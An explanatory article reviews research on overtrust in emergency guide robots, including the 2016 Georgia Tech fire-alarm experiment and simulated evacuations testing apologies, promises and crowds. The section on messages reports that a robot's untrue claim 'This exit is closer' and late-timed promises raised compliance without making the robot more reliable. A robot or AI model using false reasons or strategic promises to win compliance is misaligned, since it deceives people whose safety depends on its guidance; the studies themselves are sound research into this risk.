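# Overtrust in robots that give guidance in emergencies and safety-critical situations

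## What overtrust in a robot is and how it is measured

Overtrust in a robot is more trust than the robot's reliability or the stakes warrant. A person who overtrusts a robot underestimates how likely it is to fail, how much harm a failure would cause, or both. Researchers in human-robot interaction took the idea from older work on autopilots and factory automation. They have since studied it in staged emergencies, where a robot's wrong instruction could get someone hurt if the danger were real.

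For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar building hears a fire alarm and steps out of a meeting room into a smoky corridor, where a guide robot points left and a lit exit sign points right. The visitor cannot tell how the robot picks a route and has little time to decide. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) distinguishes evacuees, who can only choose whether to follow the robot, from operators, who can interrupt a machine and take over. Whether following is a mistake depends on how often the robot is right, how often the sign is right, and how much harm a wrong turn would do, none of which the visitor can see from the corridor.

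### Trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that robotics papers still cite widely, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, whether human or machine, expects it to help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. The two do not always occur together. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

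Wagner and Arkin (2011) wanted a definition that a robot's software could use, so they rewrote Lee and See's definition in terms of risk. They defined trust as a belief, held by a person who has put their own outcomes at risk, that another agent will act to reduce that risk. They preferred "belief" to "attitude" because a program can store a belief as a probability. This changes the meaning somewhat, though they thought it did not. In Lee and See's sequence, trust is an attitude that rests on beliefs and includes how a person feels about depending on the machine. For the visitor in the corridor, though, both definitions mean roughly that the visitor expects the robot to lead the way out and will suffer if it does not.

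The risk-based account also includes a test for whether a situation involves trust. Wagner, Robinette and Howard require that the person act without knowing what the robot will do. The outcome must depend on the robot if the person follows it, but not if the person goes their own way. Following good guidance must give the person the best outcome and following bad guidance the worst, with going their own way in between. The person must also think good guidance is likely enough. The corridor example meets these conditions if the robot may know a short way out but could lead the visitor to a dead end, while the sign marks a longer but safe route. It does not meet them if the visitor never notices the sign, because a person who sees only one option has not decided to trust the robot.

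Wagner and colleagues tested whether these conditions match how people ordinarily use the word "trust". They recruited 128 people online to read twelve short stories each, about investments, hiring and finding a way through a building, and say whether the choice in each story showed trust. In 93% of 640 responses, readers agreed that the stories built to meet the conditions involved trust. For the stories built to break a condition, agreement fell to 66% of 896 responses. Readers tended to invent reasons for their answers when a story did not resemble anything in daily life. People evidently use the word more loosely than the theory defines it, which matters when an experimenter asks them afterwards whether they trusted a robot.

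*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports that the field still has no agreed definition of trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review of 34 articles, found that almost 30% of them gave no definition.

### Competing definitions of overtrust

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do. They call trust calibrated when it matches the machine's capability, and distrust when it falls short, though robotics papers more often call the latter undertrust.

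*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) is a research agenda from a workshop of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and others. The participants had trouble settling on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust, but they agreed that it occurs where people expect a robot to perform beyond its actual constraints. The agenda also quotes a definition based on risk, in which a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate the loss, the chance that the robot will make a mistake, or both.

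Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) studied security in *Piggybacking Robots* by having a robot ask students to let it into a locked dormitory. They defined overtrust differently, as the belief that the robot will neither deceive a person nor put that person at risk.

These definitions can classify the same person differently. Suppose the visitor knows that the robot is a poor guide but follows it because they think the smoke is part of a drill and the choice doesn't matter. If the fire is real, the visitor has underestimated the possible loss, which counts as overtrust under the risk definition. It doesn't count under Lee and See's definition or the workshop's, because the visitor judged the robot's abilities correctly.

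Suppose a thief sends a robot that works perfectly. The robot meets everyone's expectations about performance, so a definition based on performance would not count letting it in as overtrust. Booth and colleagues' definition fits this case well, but it fits the corridor case badly because it does not allow for degrees. A visitor who thinks the robot is right 97% of the time recognizes a small risk, and so does not hold the belief that the definition describes, even if the robot is actually wrong on half its trips.

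Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry by the robot as overtrust, even when the people who let it in had wondered whether it carried a bomb. Those people did not believe the robot was harmless, so the count measures whether people let the robot in rather than whether they held the belief in the definition.

The risk definition is the most useful for emergencies because it separates two errors that need different corrections. People who overestimate the robot need to learn how often it fails, while those who mistake the alarm for a drill need to know that the fire is real.

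### The decision as an expected loss

Wagner and colleagues use a standard formula for risk: multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. In the corridor, let a wrong route cost the same amount L whichever guide the visitor follows. If the robot is right with probability r and the sign with probability s, then

- following the robot costs (1 − r)L in expectation;
- following the sign costs (1 − s)L in expectation.

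If a robot is right 60% of the time and a sign is right 95% of the time, the expected loss is 0.40L from following the robot and 0.05L from following the sign. But a visitor who believes the robot is right 97% of the time will expect a loss of only 0.03L from following it, and so will choose it over the sign. The visitor reasons correctly from a false belief, and overtrusts the robot because they underestimate its chance of failure.

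If the robot really is right 97% of the time, a visitor who holds the same belief and turns down the same corridor is not overtrusting it, and refusing to follow it would be a mistake. An observer who sees only the visitor walking after the robot cannot tell whether the visitor is overtrusting it.

The outcome of a single trip also doesn't show whether a visitor overtrusted the robot. Assume that exactly one corridor leads out and that the robot and the sign make errors independently. When they point in different directions, one of them must be wrong. The 97% robot is right in about 63% of these disagreements, so a well-informed visitor should follow it but will still go wrong more than a third of the time. The 60% robot is right in only about 7% of them.

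The size of the loss, L, doesn't affect the choice if both errors cause the same loss. Misjudging L can change the choice only when the routes differ in some other way. If the sign's route is longer and takes extra time and effort, c, the robot looks better whenever (s − r)L is less than c. With the true figures of 0.95 and 0.60, this is the case for any L below about 2.9c. A visitor who knows exactly how unreliable the robot is will therefore still follow it if they think a wrong turn would be only a little worse than the longer walk. In a burning building that estimate is dangerously low. In a laboratory corridor with harmless smoke it may be accurate, and then the visitor has not misjudged anything.

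People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Wagner, Robinette and Howard compare the expected loss with a threshold for each person. This threshold can vary with the kind of loss, so someone who is relaxed about losing money may be cautious about injury. Two visitors with the same beliefs about the robot can act differently just because their thresholds differ.

Measuring overtrust requires knowing how reliable the robot actually is, a requirement that is easy to overlook. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) asked participants to decide what to do when a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. They were more likely to follow the robot, and their most common explanation for the conflict was that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. The paper describes this as a tendency toward overtrust, but because people do misremember, that description is right only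 if the robot was less reliable than the person's memory.

### Calibration and neighbouring terms

Undertrust is the opposite error, in which a person trusts a robot less than its reliability warrants and so rejects useful help. Lee and See give industrial examples of both errors. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take over as it flew the plane into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) associates undertrust with lost efficiency and overtrust with lost safety. That division suits a factory, but in a fire undertrust also threatens safety, because a person who ignores a reliable robot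 can die.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the robot's actual reliability in the task at hand. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust match differences in capability, so a person with poor resolution trusts a good robot and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A robot may be good at finding meeting rooms but bad at finding exits, or navigate well until smoke covers its sensors, and someone who trusts the robot as a whole will miss the difference. Trust can also match reliability by luck. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "justified trust" for cases where the robot's abilities meet people's expectations and the robot also gives them enough information to understand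 its behaviour.

Three further terms describe what people do or tend to do.

- Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system over conflicting information. The visitor who reads the exit sign and follows the robot anyway may be showing it. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish it from complacency, in which people stop watching a system that needs watching.
- Compliance is doing what the robot instructs or requests, for whatever reason. It includes obeying out of politeness or curiosity, or because no other choice comes to mind.
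- Overreliance is accepting a system's advice when the advice is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, and notes that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or find out what the system can do.

A visitor who follows the robot to a dead end has complied with its guidance and over-relied on it, but whether they also overtrusted it depends on what they believed.

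### Behavioural and self-report measures

Experimenters measure trust by recording what people do or by asking them about it, usually afterwards. Booth and colleagues describe a split in the field between researchers who rely on questionnaires and researchers who equate trust with compliance, and they used both methods. They noted whether each person helped the robot through the door, then asked for a rating of trust in autonomous systems on a five-point scale. The two measures had a modest positive correlation of 0.38. The direction of influence is unclear, because people gave the rating after the encounter and may have adjusted it to fit what they had done. The question was also about autonomous systems in general rather than this robot. In research on trust between people, Lee and See found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific partner.

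One advantage of measuring behaviour is that the outcome is clear, because an evacuee either follows the robot or does not. Wagner, Robinette and Howard prefer all-or-nothing choices partly for this reason, and partly because people tend to choose ratings near the middle of a scale. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also recommends behavioural evidence over reported attitudes, and repeated encounters over a single one.

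However, compliance alone does not show why someone followed a robot. Wagner, Robinette and Howard describe an online maze in which players could earn a bonus for getting out quickly. After a robot guided them badly, players reported less trust in it, but many chose it again for the next maze because, according to their comments, they thought a poor guide was better than none. A researcher who saw only these choices would conclude that trust had largely survived, even though the questionnaires suggested that it had collapsed. Researchers still disagree about how far compliance is evidence of trust.

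Neither measure provides the other two quantities in the expected-loss calculation, the true reliability and the true loss. Ethics boards forbid experimenters to put participants in real danger, so the loss is either pretended or small. Wagner, Robinette and Howard found that a few dollars often did not make people think about risk at all. Reliability is even harder to establish, because many studies use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems autonomous. Aroyo and colleagues warn that a clever operator can lead participants to overestimate the robot's ability. The method lets experimenters script a visible error, such as a needless detour, and then watch whether people obey the robot's next instruction. But a scripted robot has no long-run success rate, so the experimenters must judge how much trust it deserved after the error.

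## The fire-alarm experiment in which people followed a faulty robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, reports an experiment that Robinette ran for his doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. A robot guided volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. While each volunteer was inside, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot then directed the volunteer away from the entrance they had used. All 26 people in the main comparison went where the robot directed them, although half of them had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in exploratory versions in which the robot failed more seriously, and three of them left by a marked exit instead.

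### What the experimenters expected

The team hoped to station groups of robots in high-rise buildings to point occupants towards exits, according to Georgia Tech's announcement of the results, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* People often stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds, and those who leave sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach the entrance they know. Crowding on the way out can kill, and Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, cite the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died.

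A fixed exit sign doesn't change when a corridor is blocked, and a central announcement can be wrong. Wagner recalls in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told evacuees to return to their desks. A robot with current information could send people to a safer exit if they followed it rather than the sign and their own habits. The team therefore wanted people to prefer the robot to the exit sign.

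Before the experiment, the team worried that people would trust the robot too little. Robinette told New Scientist that they thought they would have to do something to prove the robot trustworthy, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). He also told Larson, in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots*, that they had not necessarily expected people to follow even a robot that had guided them well, and that most of the other robotics researchers he talked to had not expected ordinary people to trust robots straight away. The team's earlier on-screen experiments supported this view. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reported that users could lose much of their trust in a robot after a single mistake. The team expected that people would stop following a robot that had just guided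 them badly when the alarm went off.

### The robot and the walk to the meeting room

Before the fire experiment, the team studied how a robot should give directions. They simulated six designs, each giving four instructions from near and far, and asked people what the instructions meant. A wheeled robot with a changeable display and several arms was the clearest, while people did not understand a robot that only moved about. The team repeated the test with videos of a physical robot, and again with people who met the robot in person, and the results differed little. About 370 people took part in total. This preparation makes it unlikely that participants in the fire experiment misread the robot's arms.

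The robot was a customized Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research machine. It was brightly coloured, with white arms for pointing and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher controlled it, a method known as Wizard of Oz, and its mistakes were deliberate.

The 42 volunteers were mostly college students, and most had some connection with Georgia Tech. Each received $10. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the experimenters told them that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a test on it. The experimenters also said that they were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, but participants did not know that there would be an emergency. A university ethics board approved the procedure.

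In the main comparison, 13 people had efficient guidance to the meeting room. The other 13 had circuitous guidance, in which the robot led them into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. The robot's emergency sign stayed unlit on the way.

The detour delayed the second group only a little, but it was relevant evidence because the robot had failed to find a room in the same building where it would soon point out an exit. That failure was much closer to the later task than a failure to answer a question would have been.

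### The smoke and the two exits

In the meeting room, participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article unrelated to the study. The closed door hid the hallway while the experimenters filled it with smoke, which set off an alarm.

Wagner's 2021 review describes why such an emergency is hard to stage. Participants know they are in an experiment, and if the fire convinced them anyway, they might panic and hurt themselves. On a campus, word that the fire is fake can spread to students who might take part later, so experimenters should finish within a few days and nights if possible.

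When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which they reached before any exit they knew. The robot's sign was now lit, and its red LEDs were on. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building that they had never seen. The doorway they had entered through was in a different direction and was marked with exit signs. Engadget says the robot led people through the smoke, but Georgia Tech and The Christian Science Monitor say it directed them with its arms, so "following the robot" in the results seems to mean going where it pointed.

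Following the robot to the back exit was less foolish than some press reports suggested. The back exit was real, and smoke filled the hallway participants had entered through. A person could reasonably suspect that the fire was near the entrance and that the robot's makers had programmed it to account for this. Gizmodo Australia made much the same point and expressed alarm only about the later condition in which the robot pointed to a room with no way out.

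### The main result

All 26 people followed the robot in the emergency, whether they had received efficient guidance (13 people) or circuitous guidance (13 people). Computerworld New Zealand reported that all 26 had seen the robot enter the wrong room, but only half had.

How far should one detour have lowered a participant's opinion of the robot? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant starts out 90% sure that the robot is a good guide, one that is right 97% of the time, and allows a 10% chance that it is a poor guide, right only 60% of the time. A good guide would fail on a given trip 3% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the robot is a good guide is

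0.9 × 0.03 / (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 0.40.

The participant should now expect the robot to be right about 75% of the time, down from about 93% before the walk. Despite this large drop, the participant would still follow the robot if they thought the smoky route back to the entrance had less than a 75% chance of being safe. A visible failure minutes earlier was not enough to send any of the 13 back the way they had come, but they may still have noticed the detour and thought less of the robot for it.

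This is more striking because people tend to leave a building by the door they entered, so the team could have expected many participants to turn back towards the entrance. But every condition included a robot, so the experiment did not measure how many would have gone that way, through smoke, without one.

The figure of 26 also excludes four of the 30 people who, according to Engadget, started this part of the study. Two never left the meeting room, and the experimenters removed two others. Counting the two who stayed in the room, 26 of 28 people (93%) went to the robot's exit. Those two reveal little about trust in the robot, because they never came out to receive its directions. They do show that a robot waiting in the corridor cannot help people who do not respond to the alarm, which is one of the problems the team wanted evacuation robots to solve.

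### Robots that failed more badly

After this result, the team tried three more conditions with five or six participants each.

In the first, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room. An experimenter apologized, said that the robot was broken again, which implied that it had failed before, and told the participant how to reach the room alone. When the smoke came, all five people in this condition still followed the robot's directions. They had more reason to doubt the robot than the circuitous group did, because a breakdown suggests that the machine is defective, while a wrong turn might be a single mistake. But when they left the meeting room, the robot was lit up and pointing, so they may have assumed that someone had repaired it.

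In another condition, which Wagner's slides call "Incorrect Guidance", the robot made its mistake during the emergency. It pointed six participants to a dark room with no visible exit and a couch partly blocking the doorway. Two squeezed past the couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two turned round and left by the marked exit. Gizmodo Australia reported that all six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

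This is the only condition in which the robot's instruction looked plainly bad to participants, and only two of the six followed it. Reports that people followed a robot into a blocked room rest on those two people. Two others waited, neither obeying the robot nor leaving, which could have been just as dangerous in a real fire. These two and the two who obeyed make up the majority who, according to the paper, did not choose to leave safely by the way they had come in.

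In the third condition, four of the five participants followed the instructions of an immobilized robot and one left by the marked exit. These counts come from subtracting the other conditions' results from the totals Robinette gave in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited with it and 3 left by the marked exit.

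| Condition | Participants | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Took the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient guidance | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuitous guidance | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot declared broken | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Immobilized robot (by subtraction) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Directions to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Computerworld New Zealand reported that five people saw the robot break down and followed it anyway. The subtraction assumes that these five were the group whose robot was declared broken. If they were the group whose robot was immobilized, the two rows would swap places.

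On the first reading, all three people who took the marked exit had a robot that was immobilized or that pointed them to the dark room. None of the other 31 took that exit, although 18 of them had seen the robot get lost or break down beforehand. This fits the researchers' conclusion, quoted from the paper in The Christian Science Monitor, that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency. Even then, most people did not leave by the safe route. With five or six people in each group, though, the counts are too small to show how much more a failure during the emergency matters than one before it.

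Two of the experimenters later wrote that 95% of participants had either followed the robot or stood by it. Robinette's totals give 39 of 42, or 93%. The difference amounts to one person. The later figure might include one more person who stayed with the robot (40 of 42) or leave one person out of the total (39 of 41). Either way, it combines people who obeyed the robot with people who merely stayed near it, and it pools conditions in which the robot behaved very differently. The only groups in which everyone followed the robot were the 26 people in the main comparison and the five whose robot an experimenter had declared broken.

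### What participants said afterwards

In a survey after the emergency, participants gave it low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, although their ratings of confusion changed noticeably. Few had noticed the exit sign. Participants had concentrated on the robot and said they trusted it.

Few people noticed the sign, so the result is weak evidence that people prefer a robot to a conflicting sign. Most participants apparently never weighed one against the other, although news reports implied that they had by describing them as ignoring clearly marked exits. Participants did know another way out, because they had come in by it a short time before, so they were choosing between the robot and their own memory of the building. An experiment on whether people prefer a robot to a conflicting sign would need to establish that participants had read the sign before they decided.

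Most participants said they followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because they thought nobody would or could have programmed it to mislead people. Some mentioned the words on its side. According to Larson, students also described the robot as an authority figure, but Georgia Tech presents this as the researchers' own guess about why people obeyed under time pressure.

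These reasons concern the robot's purpose and its makers, and hardly any depend on how well it had performed on the walk. A participant could admit the robot was bad at finding meeting rooms and still think its makers had taken more care over fire exits, which were its advertised purpose. Robinette told Computerworld New Zealand that people seemed to trust a robot with a task as long as it claimed to be able to do it. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the robot had the same label in every condition. He told Larson he wanted to find out whether students would still trust a robot without the label. The team already had reason to think the label might matter, since in their design studies even seemingly trivial additions such as signs could change how people responded.

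The people who reached the back exit had just followed the robot without coming to harm, and they may have fitted their reasons to what they had done. People in Booth and colleagues' dormitory study may have fitted their trust ratings to their actions in the same way. The six people in the dark-room condition had seen the robot give a useless instruction, and all of them said they would not trust it again, including the two who had followed the instruction.

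The paper offers only possible explanations for why people followed the robot. Participants may have realized that they were in no real danger, young university students may be unusually trusting of technology, and some people may have followed out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. The low realism scores are consistent with the first explanation.

The paper nevertheless treats the behaviour as preliminary evidence of overtrust, and recommends that robots for dangerous situations either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Wagner said in Georgia Tech's announcement that the team had set out to ask whether people would trust rescue robots, and that a more important question might now be how to keep people from trusting them too much.

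### A larger experiment with a smoke alarm

Wagner later worked on a larger experiment of the same kind, reported in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023). The researchers again set off a smoke alarm without warning during what participants took to be an ordinary robot study. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. The experiment compared two evacuation robot designs, with some participants alone and others in groups. It had 112 participants, and 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage probably leaves out six participants, because it matches 101 out of 106 but no whole number out of 112.

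This makes it much less likely that the 2016 result was due to chance in a small sample, at least for people's willingness to follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit when an alarm sounds. It adds less about the effect of earlier failures. The main evidence on that from physical experiments in this line of work still comes from the 13 people who watched the robot circle in the wrong room and the handful who saw it break down.

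## Simulated evacuations in which one mistake put people off

In an earlier on-screen study, *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette and colleagues found that 71% of participants followed a robot in a simulated emergency if it had guided them efficiently beforehand, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour. In a real building, all 13 people who saw a robot take a similar detour still followed it.

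### The virtual office

Participants moved through a simulated three-dimensional office on their own computers. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $2 each. Nearly all were in the United States, and their average age was 32.

After some practice, each participant followed a simulated wheeled robot to a meeting room. The robot had two arms for pointing and signs identifying it as an emergency guide. The efficient robot went straight to the room, while the circuitous one first led participants through and around another room. Participants then said whether the robot had done a good job. Next, they read that a fire alarm had gone off, that they would not survive unless they got out quickly, and that their choice of route would not affect their pay. A timer on the screen counted down from 30 seconds.

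The robot pointed to an unmarked exit. A clearly visible exit sign pointed to a different exit about as far away, and participants could also go back to the main entrance. Following the robot was therefore not a mistake in this simulation. The experiment measured whether people would still depend on the robot and did not penalize them if they did.

Of the 56 people whom the robot guided efficiently, 55 said it had done a good job and 40 (71%) followed it in the emergency. Of the 58 who took the detour and received no message, 21 said it had done a good job, 14 (24%) followed it in the emergency and 12 said they had trusted it. Because more than a third of the detour group said the robot had done a good job, the drop from 71% to 24% may understate the effect of a mistake that people recognize.

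Across all the conditions, 149 people did not follow the robot. Of these, 126 took the nearby marked exit, 11 went back to the main entrance, 7 found a marked exit further away and 5 failed to get out in time. In the physical fire experiment, by contrast, few participants had noticed the exit sign.

### Apologies, promises and a reason

Six of the study's eight conditions combined the detour with a speech bubble above the robot, either in the meeting room straight after the detour or in the corridor during the emergency. The paper's text gives percentages only for the two groups without a bubble. The other counts below are worked out from the paper's significance tests, and together they match its total of 170 followers.

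| Guidance and message | When the bubble appeared | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, no bubble | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Detour, no bubble | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Detour, empty bubble | During the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Detour, "I promise to be a better guide next time." | After the detour | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Detour, apology for taking so long | After the detour | 14 of 34 (41%) |
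| Detour, "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Detour, apology for taking so long | During the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Detour, "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

Neither message given straight after the detour raised the share of participants who followed the robot significantly above 24%. All three messages given during the emergency did, bringing it to roughly the share who followed the efficient robot. The researchers had predicted that timing would make no difference, because they had already found that participants understood and remembered messages given straight after the detour. The result also surprised them because only one survey question and a short paragraph about the fire separated the two moments. They suggested that people give little weight to a promise about "next time" because there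 may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a decision they are already facing.

The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003; a gap this large would be very unlikely if timing had no effect). The early and late apologies did not differ significantly (p = 0.089).

The statement "This exit is closer" worked without any mention of the detour. It gave people a reason to pass a marked exit, which otherwise seemed an odd thing to do. The reason was not really true, because the two exits were about equally far away, but participants accepted it without trying to check.

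None of these messages was evidence that the robot had become a better guide. Participants who thought it less reliable after the detour had no good reason to change their minds because of a promise. The researchers recommended that a robot wait to address a mistake until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it. That advice is about getting people to follow the robot, and nothing in the experiment suggests it would work less well if the robot were about to be wrong again.

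### The people who failed the comprehension check

The researchers recruited 480 people and removed 30, mostly for taking part more than once or leaving too much of the survey blank. They then asked participants which of nine descriptions matched the robot's message. Of the remaining 450, 29% failed this check, leaving 319 for the analysis.

Almost all of these losses seem to have come from the six groups that saw a speech bubble. If all eight groups started with about 56 people, the early-promise group lost more than half of its members.

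Excluding people who failed the check probably inflated the results for the late messages. Someone who ran straight for the exit sign without reading the bubble would have failed, while someone who stopped to read it was already paying attention to the robot. The group with the empty bubble also shrank, to 38 people, and 39% of them followed the robot although it had told them nothing, compared with 24% of the group without a bubble. That difference could be due to chance. The early promise and apology did no better than the empty bubble. The late promise and "This exit is closer" still did clearly better, but the late apology's advantage is uncertain.

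Under the harsher assumption that none of the people the check removed from the late groups followed the robot, the share who followed it would fall to about 46% for the promise, 54% for the claim about the exit and 38% for the apology. The messages probably did persuade many people, but the published rates apply to those who read and remembered them. The exclusions hardly affect the difference between 71% and 24%, because those two groups had no message to remember.

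### Why the timing mattered

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment with 558 people in a similar virtual office and varied it to find out why late messages worked. After an early message, 23% of participants followed the robot, compared with 70% after a late message that stayed on screen. The figure was 68% when the late message disappeared after five seconds and 53% when it disappeared after three. This suggests that people have to take in the words for the message to work.

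The researchers also shortened the survey between the detour and the emergency, in case the memory of an early apology faded. The share of participants who followed the robot rose to 33% after an early message and fell to 58% after a late one. The researchers took this as a sign that memories of both the message and the mistake fade quickly, but neither change was statistically significant.

Removing the emergency made more difference. When the researchers asked people to leave the building and hid the timer, 42% followed after an early message and 50% after a late one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The timing effect may therefore depend on people being in a hurry, when they tend to act on the few cues they notice.

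The comprehension check removed 234 people from this study, or 45% of those who had submitted valid data, so the doubts about selection are even stronger here. The paper summarizes the 2015 results for apologies and promises as 40% for early messages and 79% for late ones, but those figures match the results for promises alone. With apologies included, the figures are about 41% and 70%.

### Choosing the robot again in a maze

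In the office simulations, people could follow an exit sign instead of the robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) removed that option in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Participants had to get out of two unfamiliar mazes, and before each one they chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first maze the robot either went straight to the exit, took about 90 seconds to find it, or stopped in a corner well away from it.

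The first experiment, mentioned earlier, had 106 participants and offered them a bonus for speed. Of the 60 people whom the robot guided badly, 42 (70%) chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 (83%) who followed an efficient robot. In the second experiment, 129 people had to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. Only about half chose the robot again after it failed, compared with 29 of 30 after efficient guidance. In both experiments, the share who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points after a failure.

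The imagined danger also made people more cautious at the start. About 70% chose the robot for the first maze in the emergency version, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many who declined said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. An earlier version of the paper, Robinette, Wagner and Howard's *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), reports that 26% of participants in the bonus version and 12% in the emergency version chose a robot for the second maze that they did not say they trusted. People's choices therefore matched their stated trust more closely in the emergency version.

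Half of the people in the emergency version still went back to a robot that had just failed them. Some were curious, some thought it would do better this time, and others thought it had done better than they could have alone. They may have been encouraged by reading in the instructions that only about half of people survived without a robot.

It made no significant difference whether the robot had been slow or had stopped in the wrong place. The researchers chose these two failures after pilot tests in which participants often did not realize the robot had failed. Some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others saw a robot repeatedly drive into a wall and did not understand that it was stuck. The sharp loss of trust on screen therefore applies to mistakes people can recognize, and a guide robot in a real building could fail in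 ways that are harder to notice.

### Following the robot or the crowd

Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), tested what happens when other people go a different way. They divided 480 people equally among eight conditions in another virtual office. For half the participants, the robot made a figure of eight around an office on the way to the meeting room. When the emergency began, participants had 40 seconds to get out. In some conditions, a single robot led them towards an exit (shepherding). In others, a stationary robot pointed to another robot further along the route (handoff). Half the participants also saw animated people running in the opposite direction.

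| Conditions in the emergency | Followed a robot that had made no mistake | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

This study excluded only two people, who could not finish it, so its rates do not depend on who remembered a message. The detour reduced the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 points with one. With groups of about 60, chance could explain the 15-point drop. When the robots only pointed, almost everyone went with the crowd if there was one.

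Even on screen, a mistake did not always drive people away. After a detour, only 24% of people in the 2015 study followed the robot rather than the exit sign or their own memory, and only 12% in this one followed a leading robot against the crowd. Where people had neither a sign nor a crowd to go by, between half and 70% stayed with a robot that led them. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in how the robot moved and how long people had. It does not explain the physical fire experiment, where people knew another way out and the robot apparently only pointed. Pointing was the method that persuaded the fewest people on screen.

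Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) later had an on-screen robot explain its directions when they conflicted with the movement of a crowd. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot, even when they contained no useful information. The message "This exit is closer" had produced a similar effect five years earlier.

### Virtual reality

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system meant to be more frightening than a countdown on a home computer and easier to stage than a realistic emergency in a building. Participants first meet a physical robot, then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the room and the robot. They walk by sliding their feet while the robot takes them on a tour of university buildings. The robot makes two obvious navigation errors before either a fire breaks out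 or an attacker starts shooting.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), explain how the shooting version deals with two weaknesses of earlier experiments. Before the attack, the robot tells participants that they can leave by any exit and has them choose one and lead the way out, so they have less reason to think that the experiment requires them to follow it. In a comparison group, the robot announces an emergency and shuts down, which shows what people do without its advice. For everyone else, either a humanoid or a less humanlike robot gives a series of bad recommendations and finally tries to lead them past nearby exits that other characters have used to escape, towards a more distant one near the attacker.

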